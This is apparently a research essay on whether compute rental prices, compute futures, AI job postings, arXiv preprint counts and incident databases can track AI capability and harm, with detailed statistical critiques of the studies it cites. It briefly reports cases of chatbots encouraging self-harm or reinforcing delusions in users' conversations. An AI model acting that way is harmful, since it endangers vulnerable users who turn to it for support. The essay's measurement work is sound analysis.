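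The fastest series, SemiAnalysis's hourly composite for the H100, did not show the rise. It averaged $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026. One likely reason is that providers usually set a fixed price for *on-demand* capacity, which customers can start and stop at will, and change it only when too many chips are idle or none are. On-demand H100 prices stayed between $2.20 and $3.00 from October to January, and the chips were sold out in February. SemiAnalysis also notes that posted prices often change only after contract prices have. It prefers utilization, the share of chips in use, as a rapid signal.

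Utilization would probably have given a few weeks' notice, because buyers took up most of the remaining spare capacity during January and February. But it can't exceed 100%, so it stops being informative when a shortage becomes severe. It is also hard for outsiders to observe. In Sarı's November data, 30% of H100 listings were marked available, but these were catalog entries, not counts of chips. For AMD's MI300X, 84% of listings had an unknown stock status.

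### What rental prices could still lead

Even if compute rental prices lag released capability, they may lead something else, and the best candidate is probably developers' costs. If a company rents all its chips on one-year contracts, with one-twelfth expiring each month, a 38% jump in the market price raises its average cost by about 3% in the first month and by the full 38% only after a year. An outsider who watched new contract prices could see much of that increase coming. It is harder to predict whether the company would then train fewer models, raise its prices or borrow more.

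Rents may also lead supply. High rents make it worthwhile to buy more chips. Epoch AI estimates that buying chips takes about six months and building a data center to hold them takes a year or two. The autumn of 2026 roughly fits this pattern. In late November, eight months after the spring shortage, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. In December, the same publication's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI startups were quietly trying to pass capacity on to others.

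One episode can't establish a lead, though, and this one had other causes. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that new restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips may free up capacity for American developers. Anthropic was also returning chips, and SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. A change in export rules can therefore lower the price of compute without any slowdown in AI, possibly while American developers gain access to more of it.

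It is unclear whether rents in general were falling. Ornn's B200 price was rising strongly at about the same time, and 中财网 described spot prices as stable apart from a small one-off drop. Reports of idle servers and of record prices could both be accurate if long commitments were in surplus while chips available immediately were scarce.

There is less reason to think that rents lead customers' spending on AI. Phillips (2026) reported on November 30, in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, that GPU rents had risen over the year while growth in spending by AI's business users had slowed sharply. Usage was still surging, but the price of each unit had dropped. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the companies using AI the most were slowing their spending the fastest.

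### Computing that never reaches the rental market

Frontier developers rarely depend on the market that the indexes measure, which is the largest gap for anyone worried about dangerous capability. They use chips that they or their partners own, or rent chips for four or five years at a time. SemiAnalysis describes single deals for 50 or 100 megawatts, enough to power tens of thousands of the newest GPUs. One-year contracts mostly serve other customers and demand that spills over from the large buyers. If a frontier developer moved half its own chips from serving customers to training a much more capable model, the rental price might not change at all.

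Developers do affect the prices of shorter contracts at the margin. In early 2026 they rented extra chips to fill gaps until their own large clusters were ready, and they renewed old H100 contracts instead of letting the chips return to the market. The one-year price is therefore a better measure of how far developers' needs exceed their plans than of how much computing they have, since a developer that planned well would hardly affect it.

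Prices also vary widely with contract length. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what data center companies earn per megawatt of capacity each year. Contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million, recent three-year contracts more than $20 million, and five-year contracts $9.7 million to $18.7 million. An index of short rentals could double while most of the industry's computing, by value, stayed at its old price. The discount for longer commitments also varies. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in Silicon Data's April estimates of future prices, long contracts were sometimes no cheaper than on-demand rental because some buyers would pay extra to be sure of getting chips.

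Rental prices also combine demand for training and inference (running finished models), which have different implications for risk. More training now may lead to more capable models later, while more inference means people are using existing models more, which increases exposure. SemiAnalysis reports that the largest new systems are best for running big models, while the H100 can still offer the best value for some training. Even so, comparing H100 prices with those of newer chips doesn't separate training demand from inference demand, because buyers who can't get their first choice will take the other, and both prices then rise together.

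Financing costs also make rental prices harder to interpret. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two companies that rent out the same Nvidia chips, one borrowing at 7% and the other at 15%. CoreWeave pays 7% on nearly all its existing debt, but by November buyers of its ordinary bonds wanted 15% to 16%. Nvidia's chief executive says a megawatt of AI data center costs about $50 million. Repaying a loan of that size in five equal yearly installments takes $12.2 million a year at 7% and $14.9 million at 15%, so a company borrowing at the higher rate has to earn 22% more from its chips to cover the loan.

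Higher interest rates discourage new data centers, which makes computing scarcer a year or two later, but they don't immediately raise the rent on chips already running. If lenders lost confidence in AI, construction would slow and rents might eventually rise. Anyone who read rents as a measure of demand would then wrongly conclude that AI was booming.

### Compute futures

A futures market would add prices for future months to the current rental price. A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date, and the planned GPU contracts would settle in cash against one of the rental indexes. ICE and Ornn announced theirs on May 19, 2026, and Architect Financial Technologies announced its own exchange on May 28, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that the exchange company CME Group said in August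 it would list futures on H100 and B200 rents from October 5. The CME contracts would use Silicon Data's indexes.

CME did not get approval in time. In August, the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), asked for public comments and named opaque pricing and market concentration among the obstacles to a mature market, according to Sidley's *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). On September 21, it told CME that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended its review by 45 days, to November 9. 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the main concerns were whether the indexes represent the market and whether a large buyer or seller could manipulate them. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected that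 the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product. By October 29, the CFTC had received more than 100 responses and exchanges were still preparing to launch, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026).

Futures prices could help distinguish a brief disruption from a lasting change. If the price for next month jumped but the price for next year hardly moved, traders would be expecting the shortage to pass, perhaps because new data centers were about to open. If both jumped, they would be expecting it to last. Futures prices would not show whether demand or supply was responsible, because traders might expect a lasting shortage from either rapid growth in AI use or a long delay in building chip factories.

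## Job postings and preprint counts

Better AI takes researchers as well as computing power. Companies usually advertise research jobs, and many researchers post their results online as *preprints*, papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Job postings appear near the start of a research effort and preprints near the end. Anyone can collect both for free, even for companies whose chips never reach the rental market.

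### What frontier developers advertise for

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind list their open jobs online. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, sorted the early March listings by type of work. Sales and related jobs were now the largest category at both Anthropic, where they made up 31% of openings, up from 17% a year earlier, and OpenAI, where they made up 28%, up from 18%. Technical jobs helping customers adopt AI grew especially fast, from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of Anthropic's openings and 7% of OpenAI's.

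Those low figures don't show that the companies were turning away from research. Denain and Hutcheson give no earlier research shares to compare them with, and a share can fall just because another one grows. Suppose a company has 100 openings, including 17 in sales and 14 in research. If it adds 20 sales openings, the sales share rises to 31% and the research share falls to 12%, although the company wants as many researchers as before.

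Some individual postings were more revealing. OpenAI had 21 openings in its effort to design its own chips. Anthropic had none, and was instead hiring people to oversee data centers that outside firms would design and build. Another 15 OpenAI openings were for a consumer device, including one for an engineer to build imaging systems for a portable, battery-powered product and one for a researcher to run AI models on the device itself. OpenAI also had seven robotics openings, and DeepMind had nine, which suggested a humanoid robot with dexterous hands. The postings most relevant to capability trends may have been Anthropic's for a team that builds realistic settings in which models practice long tasks.

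In June, *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) did the same for DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. One question was whether these companies still depended on Nvidia's chips. ByteDance was looking for an engineer to speed up its models with software made for Nvidia chips, so it was clearly still using them for inference. In another ad, it gave preference to people who knew the Chinese Ascend and Cambricon chips. Z.ai mentioned in an ad that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on domestic chips, but GLM-Image is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than Z.ai's largest models.

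The ads did not show how much computing power any of the companies had, or whether they rented chips in foreign data centers. The second gap matters because renting abroad is a way around export controls. Wu and colleagues guess that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for the main training of large models. The postings alone could not establish this.

### Reading postings and counting them

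Analysts can read individual job ads for signs of a company's plans or count ads to follow a trend. Reading individual ads has better support. ByteDance had little reason to ask for skill with Nvidia's software unless it used Nvidia's chips, so a single ad was good evidence that it did. Counts depend on how companies write and manage their ads. Denain and Hutcheson note that one "Research Engineer" listing might lead to ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or not exist yet.

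The counts are also small. OpenAI's 21 chip openings were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, about 50 of them in research. If openings appeared independently at random, a count of 50 would typically vary by about seven, so a 14% rise could easily be noise. DeepSeek had only 47 postings altogether.

Counting choices can also change the results. When Wu and colleagues counted ads with no stated experience requirement as zero years, the average was 5.5 years for American developers and 1.6 for Chinese ones. Among ads that gave a number, the Chinese average was 3.4 years, and the gap shrank by about half.

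Job-posting counts seem to work for comparing companies at a single date. Most of Z.ai's sales and marketing job ads were for selling to businesses, while most of MiniMax's were for marketing. This fits the companies' accounts, which show that Z.ai earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by running models on its customers' own infrastructure and MiniMax earned around 70% from consumer products. The agreement with a more trusted source is useful, but it doesn't show that a *change* in postings would predict a change in revenue.

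Reading job ads has a serious limit of its own, because a missing ad is weak evidence that a company isn't doing the work. xAI advertised 27 jobs for people who produce or label training data. The other American developers had no such ads, but they also rely on human labelers and either outsource the work or hire less visibly. A company could also post a misleading ad on purpose.

The lead time a job ad gives depends on the job. If a data center takes one to two years to build, as Epoch AI estimates, an ad for someone to direct its design could appear about that long before the computing power is available. DeepSeek's ad for operations staff at a data center in Inner Mongolia probably gave much less notice. An ad for someone to build training environments might appear a few months before a model trained in them. These lead times are estimates based on how long the work takes, because neither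 study compared ad dates with later events.

Sales openings probably move with revenue instead of leading it. Anthropic's annualized revenue nearly tripled in about one quarter, around the time of the March study, so the company was probably hiring to serve demand it already had. New sales staff might still bring in more customers a few months later, which would increase exposure.

### AI in postings across the economy

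Other analysts look for AI in the job ads of all employers, usually by searching for keywords. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, searched postings from July 2024 to June 2025 for 591 keywords, then sorted the matches by the words around each mention. Only 52% were about building or using AI models. About 14% were about AI tools that the employer used for recruiting, and roughly a quarter gave too little context to classify. In food preparation, 95% of the mentions were about recruiting. A restaurant chain that started screening applicants with a chatbot could therefore raise the count without hiring anyone to work with AI.

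The count can also miss real demand. Lightcast, a company that sells job posting data, classes an ad as an AI job if it lists any of more than 350 AI skills. Magrini (2025), who works at Lightcast, points out in *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?* that some employers retrain their staff without advertising, and that others think AI skills are too common to mention. The count could therefore level off or fall as AI spreads, much as few employers now ask for email experience.

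Another approach is to check whether employers are advertising fewer of the jobs that AI can do. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) divides occupations by how much of their work people already use AI to automate, and calls those with high scores "AI-exposed." Exposure in this sense is different from the amount of AI use. The paper compares postings for the two groups in each quarter, using the quarter before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 as the baseline.

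Postings for AI-exposed occupations fell relative to the others, but the fall began before ChatGPT's release. It didn't clearly speed up afterward, and the gap stopped widening after 2023. A simple before-and-after comparison would have missed this. If postings for one group fall by a steady 2% a quarter relative to the other, their average over the eight quarters after ChatGPT's release will be about 15% lower than over the eight quarters before it. An analyst would find an "effect" of the same size at any other date.

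The economists also found no clear divergence between junior and senior jobs within the AI-exposed occupations. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) compared companies and industries instead, and found no drop in postings where AI adoption was higher. It looked only at total postings, so it could have missed companies cutting one kind of job and adding another.

Employers advertise before they hire, so job postings could lead official employment figures by perhaps a month or two. Postings can't lead AI capability in the same way, because most employers respond to tools they can already buy.

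### The surge in preprints

Most AI preprints appear on arXiv, the largest preprint server, which also covers physics, mathematics and several other fields. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's own count of monthly submissions as 9,869 in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, then roughly doubled again in two. In October they reached another record, 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

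To find out when growth changed, Contaldi (2026) fitted a trend to the monthly record and searched for the dates when its slope shifted. (An AI agent did the analysis and wrote the first draft, under Contaldi's direction.) A model with two shifts after the pandemic fits better than a model with one. With two, the shifts fall in mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out, and between December 2025 and February 2026. With only one, the best date is around the end of 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

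Preprint counts can mislead in the same way as job postings. The earlier acceleration in preprint submissions came from the growth of computer science, especially AI research, and may partly have been a recovery from a post-pandemic dip. In other fields, submissions kept growing at about 8% a year until late 2025, even though ChatGPT had by then been available for three years.

The later acceleration followed the release of several models that could work on their own for long periods, and was concentrated *outside* computer science:

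| arXiv papers | Yearly growth, January 2022 to November 2025 | Distance from that trend, December 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7% | +27% |
| All papers outside computer science | 8% | +17% |
| Computer science | 24% | +6% |
| Artificial intelligence (cs.AI) | 47% | −5% |
| Language processing (cs.CL) | 44% | −21% |
| Quantitative biology | 14% | −12% |

The mathematics and biology rows exclude papers also listed under computer science. Counted this way, mathematics submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. The increase was largest in fields that consist mainly of formal reasoning and writing, and smaller in most fields that depend on experiments or observation.

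Even a simple count of preprints can mislead. Contaldi estimates that a month with 23 weekdays brings about 13% more submissions than one with 20. Which date the search uses matters more. In February 2026, *Looks Like it is Happening…* (Woit, 2026) reported that the number of January papers in theoretical particle physics had risen from 659 to 1,137 in a year. A reader pointed out that the search had used the date of each paper's latest revision. This inflates recent counts, because authors have not yet had time to revise those papers again and so move them to a later date. By original submission date, the count rose from 544 to 617, or 13%.

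arXiv also changed its rules four times in a year, as Gault (2026) recounts. In the autumn of 2025 it stopped accepting computer science reviews and position papers that had not passed peer review. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for submitting careless AI-written work. Since October 1, each person can submit only two papers a month. All of these rules would tend to lower the count even if research stayed the same.

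Submissions still rose by 4% in the first month of the cap. Avasthi (2026), who opposes the cap, notes that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting. This may partly explain the increase.

### Papers per researcher

A rising preprint count might mean that researchers are doing more research, or that AI tools are helping the same researchers write more papers. Kusumegi and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for the second effect in a large collection of preprints. They used software to detect AI-assisted writing and assumed that each author adopted AI in the month of their first flagged paper. After that month, authors posted 24% to 89% more papers, depending on field and background. Complex language had once been a sign of quality, but papers that used it had also become worse on average.

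*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that this method would find an increase even if AI had no effect. Suppose the software flags every paper with the same probability *p*. Someone who submits *n* papers in a month then has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of at least one flag. If *p* is 0.2, that is 20% for one paper and 67% for five, so the month of supposed adoption tends to be one with many submissions. The months before it have no flagged papers by definition, so they tend to have few submissions. When the author returns to their normal rate, output looks higher than it was before the supposed adoption. In a simple model with random output, the false increase is 1/(1 − *p*) − 1, or 25% in this example.

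Renault and colleagues then tried the method on real papers. They found an apparent productivity increase of about 43% when they flagged papers with an AI detector, 45% when they flagged papers containing the word "data," "paper" or "find," and 35% when they flagged papers at random. They argue only that this method can't show that productivity has risen, not that AI leaves it unchanged.

The steady growth outside computer science until late 2025 suggests that any effect of early AI writing tools was modest, but it doesn't rule out an effect. If a fifth of authors had increased their output by 40%, the total would have risen by 8%. Spread over three years, that is less than three percentage points a year, which would be easy to miss.

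### A topic's count and its share

Suppose a topic, such as methods for supervising AI agents, had 200 papers in September 2024 and 400 in September 2026, while arXiv's total went from 20,000 to 40,000. The topic's count doubled, but its share stayed at 1%. To decide which figure better represents research effort, it helps to write the number of papers as a product:

*N* = *R* · *m* · *f*

Here *R* is the number of years of work researchers put into the topic, *m* is the number of papers each year of work produces, and *f* is the fraction of those papers that the researchers or their employers decide to publish. If AI tools doubled *m* for everyone and *R* stayed the same, effort would not have grown, and the share would be the right measure of it. If the number of researchers on every topic doubled and *m* stayed the same, effort would have doubled, and the count would be the right measure.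 The published count and share would each look the same in both cases.

Data on authors can help, but more distinct authors in a month may still mean higher output from the same people. Contaldi attributes two-thirds of the growth in mathematics papers to a larger number of distinct authors, which seems to favor the count, but these authors are distinct only within a month. A mathematician who goes from three papers a year to six will appear among a month's authors about twice as often, even without ever submitting two papers in the same month.

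Dividing by the total removes the effect of AI tools only if they raise *m* equally in every field, and they probably don't. Because mathematics submissions doubled in a year, an AI topic could lose part of its share of arXiv without losing any researchers. Dividing by papers in the same field is safer. The blog Shape of Code does this for software engineering, using the percentage of papers that mention AI or language models in their titles or abstracts. At the growth rate it found, every paper in the field would be about AI within 18 months, so this share will soon saturate, as benchmarks do.

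The definition of the topic can matter even more. Avasthi writes that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, while Contaldi's figures imply that they only doubled. Contaldi includes papers that are listed under AI but have a different primary category, which may explain much of the gap.

### What frontier developers keep private

Preprints contain only what researchers choose to publish, and the most capable AI companies now withhold much of what outsiders would want to know. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described the model's size, training data and computing power, but its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out all three, citing competition and safety. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment are a more recent example.

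Nobody can count unpublished papers, so the size of this gap is unknown. But developers have a clear incentive to keep some methods secret, because a method that makes training much cheaper is worth a great deal to a company that spends billions on computing, as long as competitors don't have it. Developers therefore often have the most reason to withhold the findings that would reveal the most about the frontier.

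The number of AI papers can rise while information about the frontier falls. Suppose researchers publish 1,000 AI papers in a year, 50 of them from frontier developers. Over the next few years, the developers double their research and produce 50% more papers per year of work, but the fraction they publish falls to a quarter of what it was. Their published output falls to 50 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.25, or about 38 papers. Everyone else does 20% more research and produces 70% more papers per year of work, so their output rises from 950 to about 1,940. The total nearly doubles, but the number of papers from frontier developers drops by a quarter, even though their research grows faster than everyone else's.

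The past year provides a rough test of preprint counts as an indicator. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress sped up after October 2025. In roughly the same period, AI preprints kept growing but did not accelerate, and the number of papers on language processing fell well below its earlier trend, so anyone relying on these counts would have missed the acceleration. The test isn't entirely fair, because arXiv had just restricted reviews and position papers in computer science, and few fields could keep growing by more than 40% a year.

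AI preprints may be more useful for following methods that anyone can copy. Wu and colleagues write that technical papers are one of the main ways Western observers learn about Chinese developers' work. Other developers could use a newly published method in their next models, so a rise in the share of papers about it might precede its wider use by a few months. That is a guess based on how often companies release models.

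Mathematics preprint counts respond to AI capability, so they lag it. Their growth changed in March or April 2026, three to six months after the release of the models that probably caused the change. Confirming such a change takes more time. In February, Woit thought the 13% rise in theoretical particle physics preprints was two to three times the size of ordinary noise, but expected to need the rest of the year for a conclusive result. The counts also don't show which fields use AI most. In a survey that Contaldi cites, mathematicians were the least likely to use a popular AI coding agent, and economists and other social scientists were the most likely.

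## Public databases of AI incidents

Incident databases record some of the harm that follows once people use AI, whereas rental prices, job postings and preprints reflect the work that goes into it. Two are large enough for a monthly series: the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Both rely mainly on news articles, so their counts depend on what journalists cover as well as what goes wrong.

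### From news story to incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated." Anyone can submit an article, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or adds to an existing one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID and found that 123 named contributors had sent 84% of all submissions. Most contributors pass on relevant articles they come across, so the count could change if a few of the most active ones stopped submitting.

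The OECD monitor is automated. A news service groups articles into events, and language models classify each event as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or unrelated news. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the monitor had recorded 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Some entries are not single events. *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (OECD, 2026) covers a research paper that analyzed nearly 400,000 chat messages from 19 people. *AI Chatbots Spark Concerns Over Teen Safety and Mental Health* (OECD, 2025) combines a Texas mother's lawsuit with a separate report on harmful chatbots.

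The monitor also processes news in four-day windows, so it can record the same incident twice if the story returns to the headlines a month later. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, so the evidence for any rise in actual cases consisted of only four events.

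Human editors keep most duplicates out of the AIID, but its incidents vary enormously in how many people they involve. AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT users experiencing suicidal ideation* lists the death of a 16-year-old as one incident with nine news reports. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253* also counts as one incident, but it covers OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence.

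Most harmful events never reach either database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognize that AI was involved, make a record and tell someone who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If half of the remaining events passed each of these six steps, the database would contain 1 in 64. The odds depend on the kind of harm. A shocking chatbot reply to an English-speaking user is much more likely to be included than a credit-scoring model that quietly penalizes people in certain neighborhoods.

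### Three reasons for a rising count

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three factors:

*I* = *E* · *h* · *r*

Here *I* is the number of recorded incidents, *E* is exposure, *h* is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, and *r* is reporting propensity. The equation is true by definition, since *r* is just the number of recorded incidents divided by the number of harmful events. (Duplicate entries can even push *r* above 1.)

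Suppose the number of recorded incidents triples in a year while AI use doubles and the share of incidents that get reported rises by half. Harm per use is then unchanged, because 3 / (2 × 1.5) = 1. If the share reported had stayed the same, harm per use would have risen by half. Nobody can tell these cases apart from the count alone, and for most kinds of AI harm nobody measures either use or the share of incidents reported.

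Self-driving cars are an exception because, since 2021, US regulators have required companies to report crashes that meet certain criteria, which should keep *r* high and fairly steady. Mengesha and colleagues used these reports to count 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that self-driving cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles.

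The mileage for 2025 is uncertain because Mengesha and colleagues estimated it by scaling up figures from Waymo, the largest operator. They used the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using either share alone would put the 2025 rate between about 4.4 and 7.5, and the rate falls in both cases.

### The AIID against mandatory crash reports

California has stricter reporting rules than the federal government. Companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this data as a reference to test how well the AIID tracks real crashes. The AIID had 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and none in 57% of the months.

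The two series overlap for 85 months by the paper's count, which fits its percentages, although the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, so one accounted for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the AIID by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

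Abraham and colleagues then had software assign each month in each series to one of six phases, based on the number of incidents and the recent trend. They took the idea from epidemiology, where officials often know roughly what stage an outbreak has reached long before they have reliable case numbers. The phases are:

- no evidenced occurrence
- rare occurrence
- rapid expansion
- endemic and unmitigated, meaning persistently common without effective controls
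- endemic and mitigated
- rare and mitigated

The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, or 13 of 85. Chance alone would have produced 9.7%, or about 8 months. Cohen's kappa expresses this as a share of the greatest possible improvement over chance:

*κ* = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.056 / 0.903 = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the AIID's phases were almost no help in inferring California's. But a high kappa was impossible because the AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months. Those months were in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, which California's series never entered because companies reported at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance. That is somewhat better than the kappa suggests, but the phases still differed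 in two-thirds of those months.

The last comparison used changepoints, dates when the typical level of a series shifts:

| Changepoint | California collisions | AIID incidents |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Yes | No |
| February 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| December 2021 | Yes | No |
| October 2022 | No | Yes |
| August 2023 | Yes | No |
| November 2024 | Yes | Yes |

The AIID matched two of California's five. It missed the one in August 2023, which is probably related to the most important event of the period. In October 2023, the company Cruise took its cars off the road after one of them struck and dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. But the AIID's incident level rose over the following six months, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a spike in media coverage.

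Journalists are responsible for only part of the mismatch. The AIID set included incidents outside California and incidents that weren't collisions, such as allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software, and a navigation app that directed drivers toward wildfires. The AIID's counts are also so small that chance affects them a great deal. If California had 10 collisions in a typical month, give or take 5, and reporters covered a random 7% of them, the correlation between news and collisions would be only about 0.4. Whatever the reasons, the test does show that the AIID's monthly count is a poor proxy for the number of self-driving collisions.

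Abraham and colleagues also divided AIID incidents by miles driven in California, and concluded that growth in driving, not in risk, accounts for the number of incidents. Their evidence is weak, because the downward trend in the rate from December 2020 to November 2024 could easily be chance (p = 0.27). The federal crash data support the conclusion much better.

### Can experts do better by reading the reports?

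Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know an industry can identify what the statistics miss. To demonstrate this, they read the AIID's self-driving reports, leaving out Tesla's cars, which a human supervises. They looked for events that changed how much self-driving cars were used in California and chose three: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 that marked its expansion, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. According to the paper, this approach identified two of the most important changes for policy.

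This was not a fair test, because no panel of experts met and the people doing the reading had already analyzed the California data they were trying to match. They deliberately ignored the companies' safety reports but could hardly forget what they knew about Cruise.

The California changepoints also match these events only loosely. The nearest ones came six months before the June 2022 crash and two months before Cruise's withdrawal. With five changepoints in 74 months, a randomly chosen month has a 76% chance of being within six months of one and a 34% chance of being within two months. The February 2016 incident came before the comparison began. Nothing identified in the reading falls near the other three changepoints.

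A more basic problem is that this method can't show whether the cars are becoming more dangerous. Abraham and colleagues assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that incidents depend mainly on miles driven. They therefore held *h* fixed in the formula and looked for changes in *E*. They acknowledge that the result describes deployment and not underlying risk. Reading incident reports this way can therefore help to date a company's expansion. In a better test, experts who had never seen the California data would write down their dates first.

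### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

There is no mandatory record of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or voices of real people, and nobody counts how many people make them. As a proxy for exposure, Abraham and colleagues used stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users can star a project to bookmark it. The researchers added up the stars of eight popular face-swapping and voice-cloning projects and halved each star's weight every two years to allow for tools becoming obsolete.

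Abraham and colleagues then fitted a model that predicted the AIID's monthly deepfake incidents from this index, a curved time trend and Google searches for "deepfake". They looked for sudden changes in the gap between actual and predicted incidents. The AIID had 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Raw counts surged in 2023, but the gap widened earlier, in March 2022, and stayed above its previous level for the remaining 43 months. The researchers call this an irreversible shift and say it coincided with the mainstream release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion.

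Roop and FaceFusion appeared too late to explain the supposed break. Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source software, lists Roop's GitHub project as created on May 28, 2023, and FaceFusion's on August 17, 2023, which are 14 and 17 months after the break. These dates fit the 2023 surge in raw counts much better. The paper elsewhere calls Roop the tool that set off the "2023 viral explosion."

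The break's date also depends on the settings. When Abraham and colleagues reran the analysis to check how quickly stars should lose their weight, the main break came in February 2022 or September 2021. In a version that divided the period more finely, the gap rose in two steps, in October 2021 and January 2023, and only the second took it above its long-run average. Although incidents had reached a record 13.2 a month, the gap in this version returned almost to its long-run average from February 2025, which is hard to reconcile with an irreversible shift.

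The gap returned to normal partly because the star index had grown so much, so the quality of that index is very important. Stars remain after people stop using a program, and the index leaves out commercial apps. If stars tripled while deepfake use and incidents both doubled, incidents per star would fall by a third even though harm per use had not changed. The model's time trend also already accounts for growth in incidents, so the gap measures departures from that growth, not the level of harm per use.

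Still, people want confident statements about such trends. In early 2026, an AIID blog post described deepfake-enabled fraud as "now a default business model." Four days later, *The Guardian* reported that a "study" had found deepfake fraud on an industrial scale. Such headlines might also lead readers to notice and submit more cases, which would raise *r*.

### Asking a narrower question

Mengesha and colleagues, some of whom also co-wrote the other paper, compare two periods, usually years, rather than trying to find phases in a monthly series. They begin by writing a precise question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which events count as harm, and over what period. For example, in how many conversations per year does a chatbot encourage self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when an American user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm?

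The analyst then estimates exposure and harm separately, using direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports, if it exists. Otherwise, the analyst combines partial sources or, if those are too limited, asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts can't agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result.

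The directions of the two trends give one of four trajectories:

| | Harm per unit of exposure falling | Harm per unit of exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

These labels don't describe the total amount of harm. Self-driving crashes come out as "mitigating" even though their number nearly doubled.

The option to leave a trend unclassified may be the most valuable part of the framework. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify the trend in data breaches from AI-enabled attacks on large financial companies. In data collected by Verizon, breaches at companies known to be large fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose by about 40%. The company's size was unknown in most cases. There was also no count of failed attacks, which is needed to estimate exposure.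 Mengesha and colleagues left the trend unclassified, as they did for deepfake investment scams and wrongful arrests based on facial recognition.

They classified the self-harm question as "mitigating." To estimate exposure, they started with the number of Americans using chatbots each week and applied OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. To estimate harm, they multiplied exposure by the share of responses that OpenAI had judged undesirable in its own tests, which they put at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

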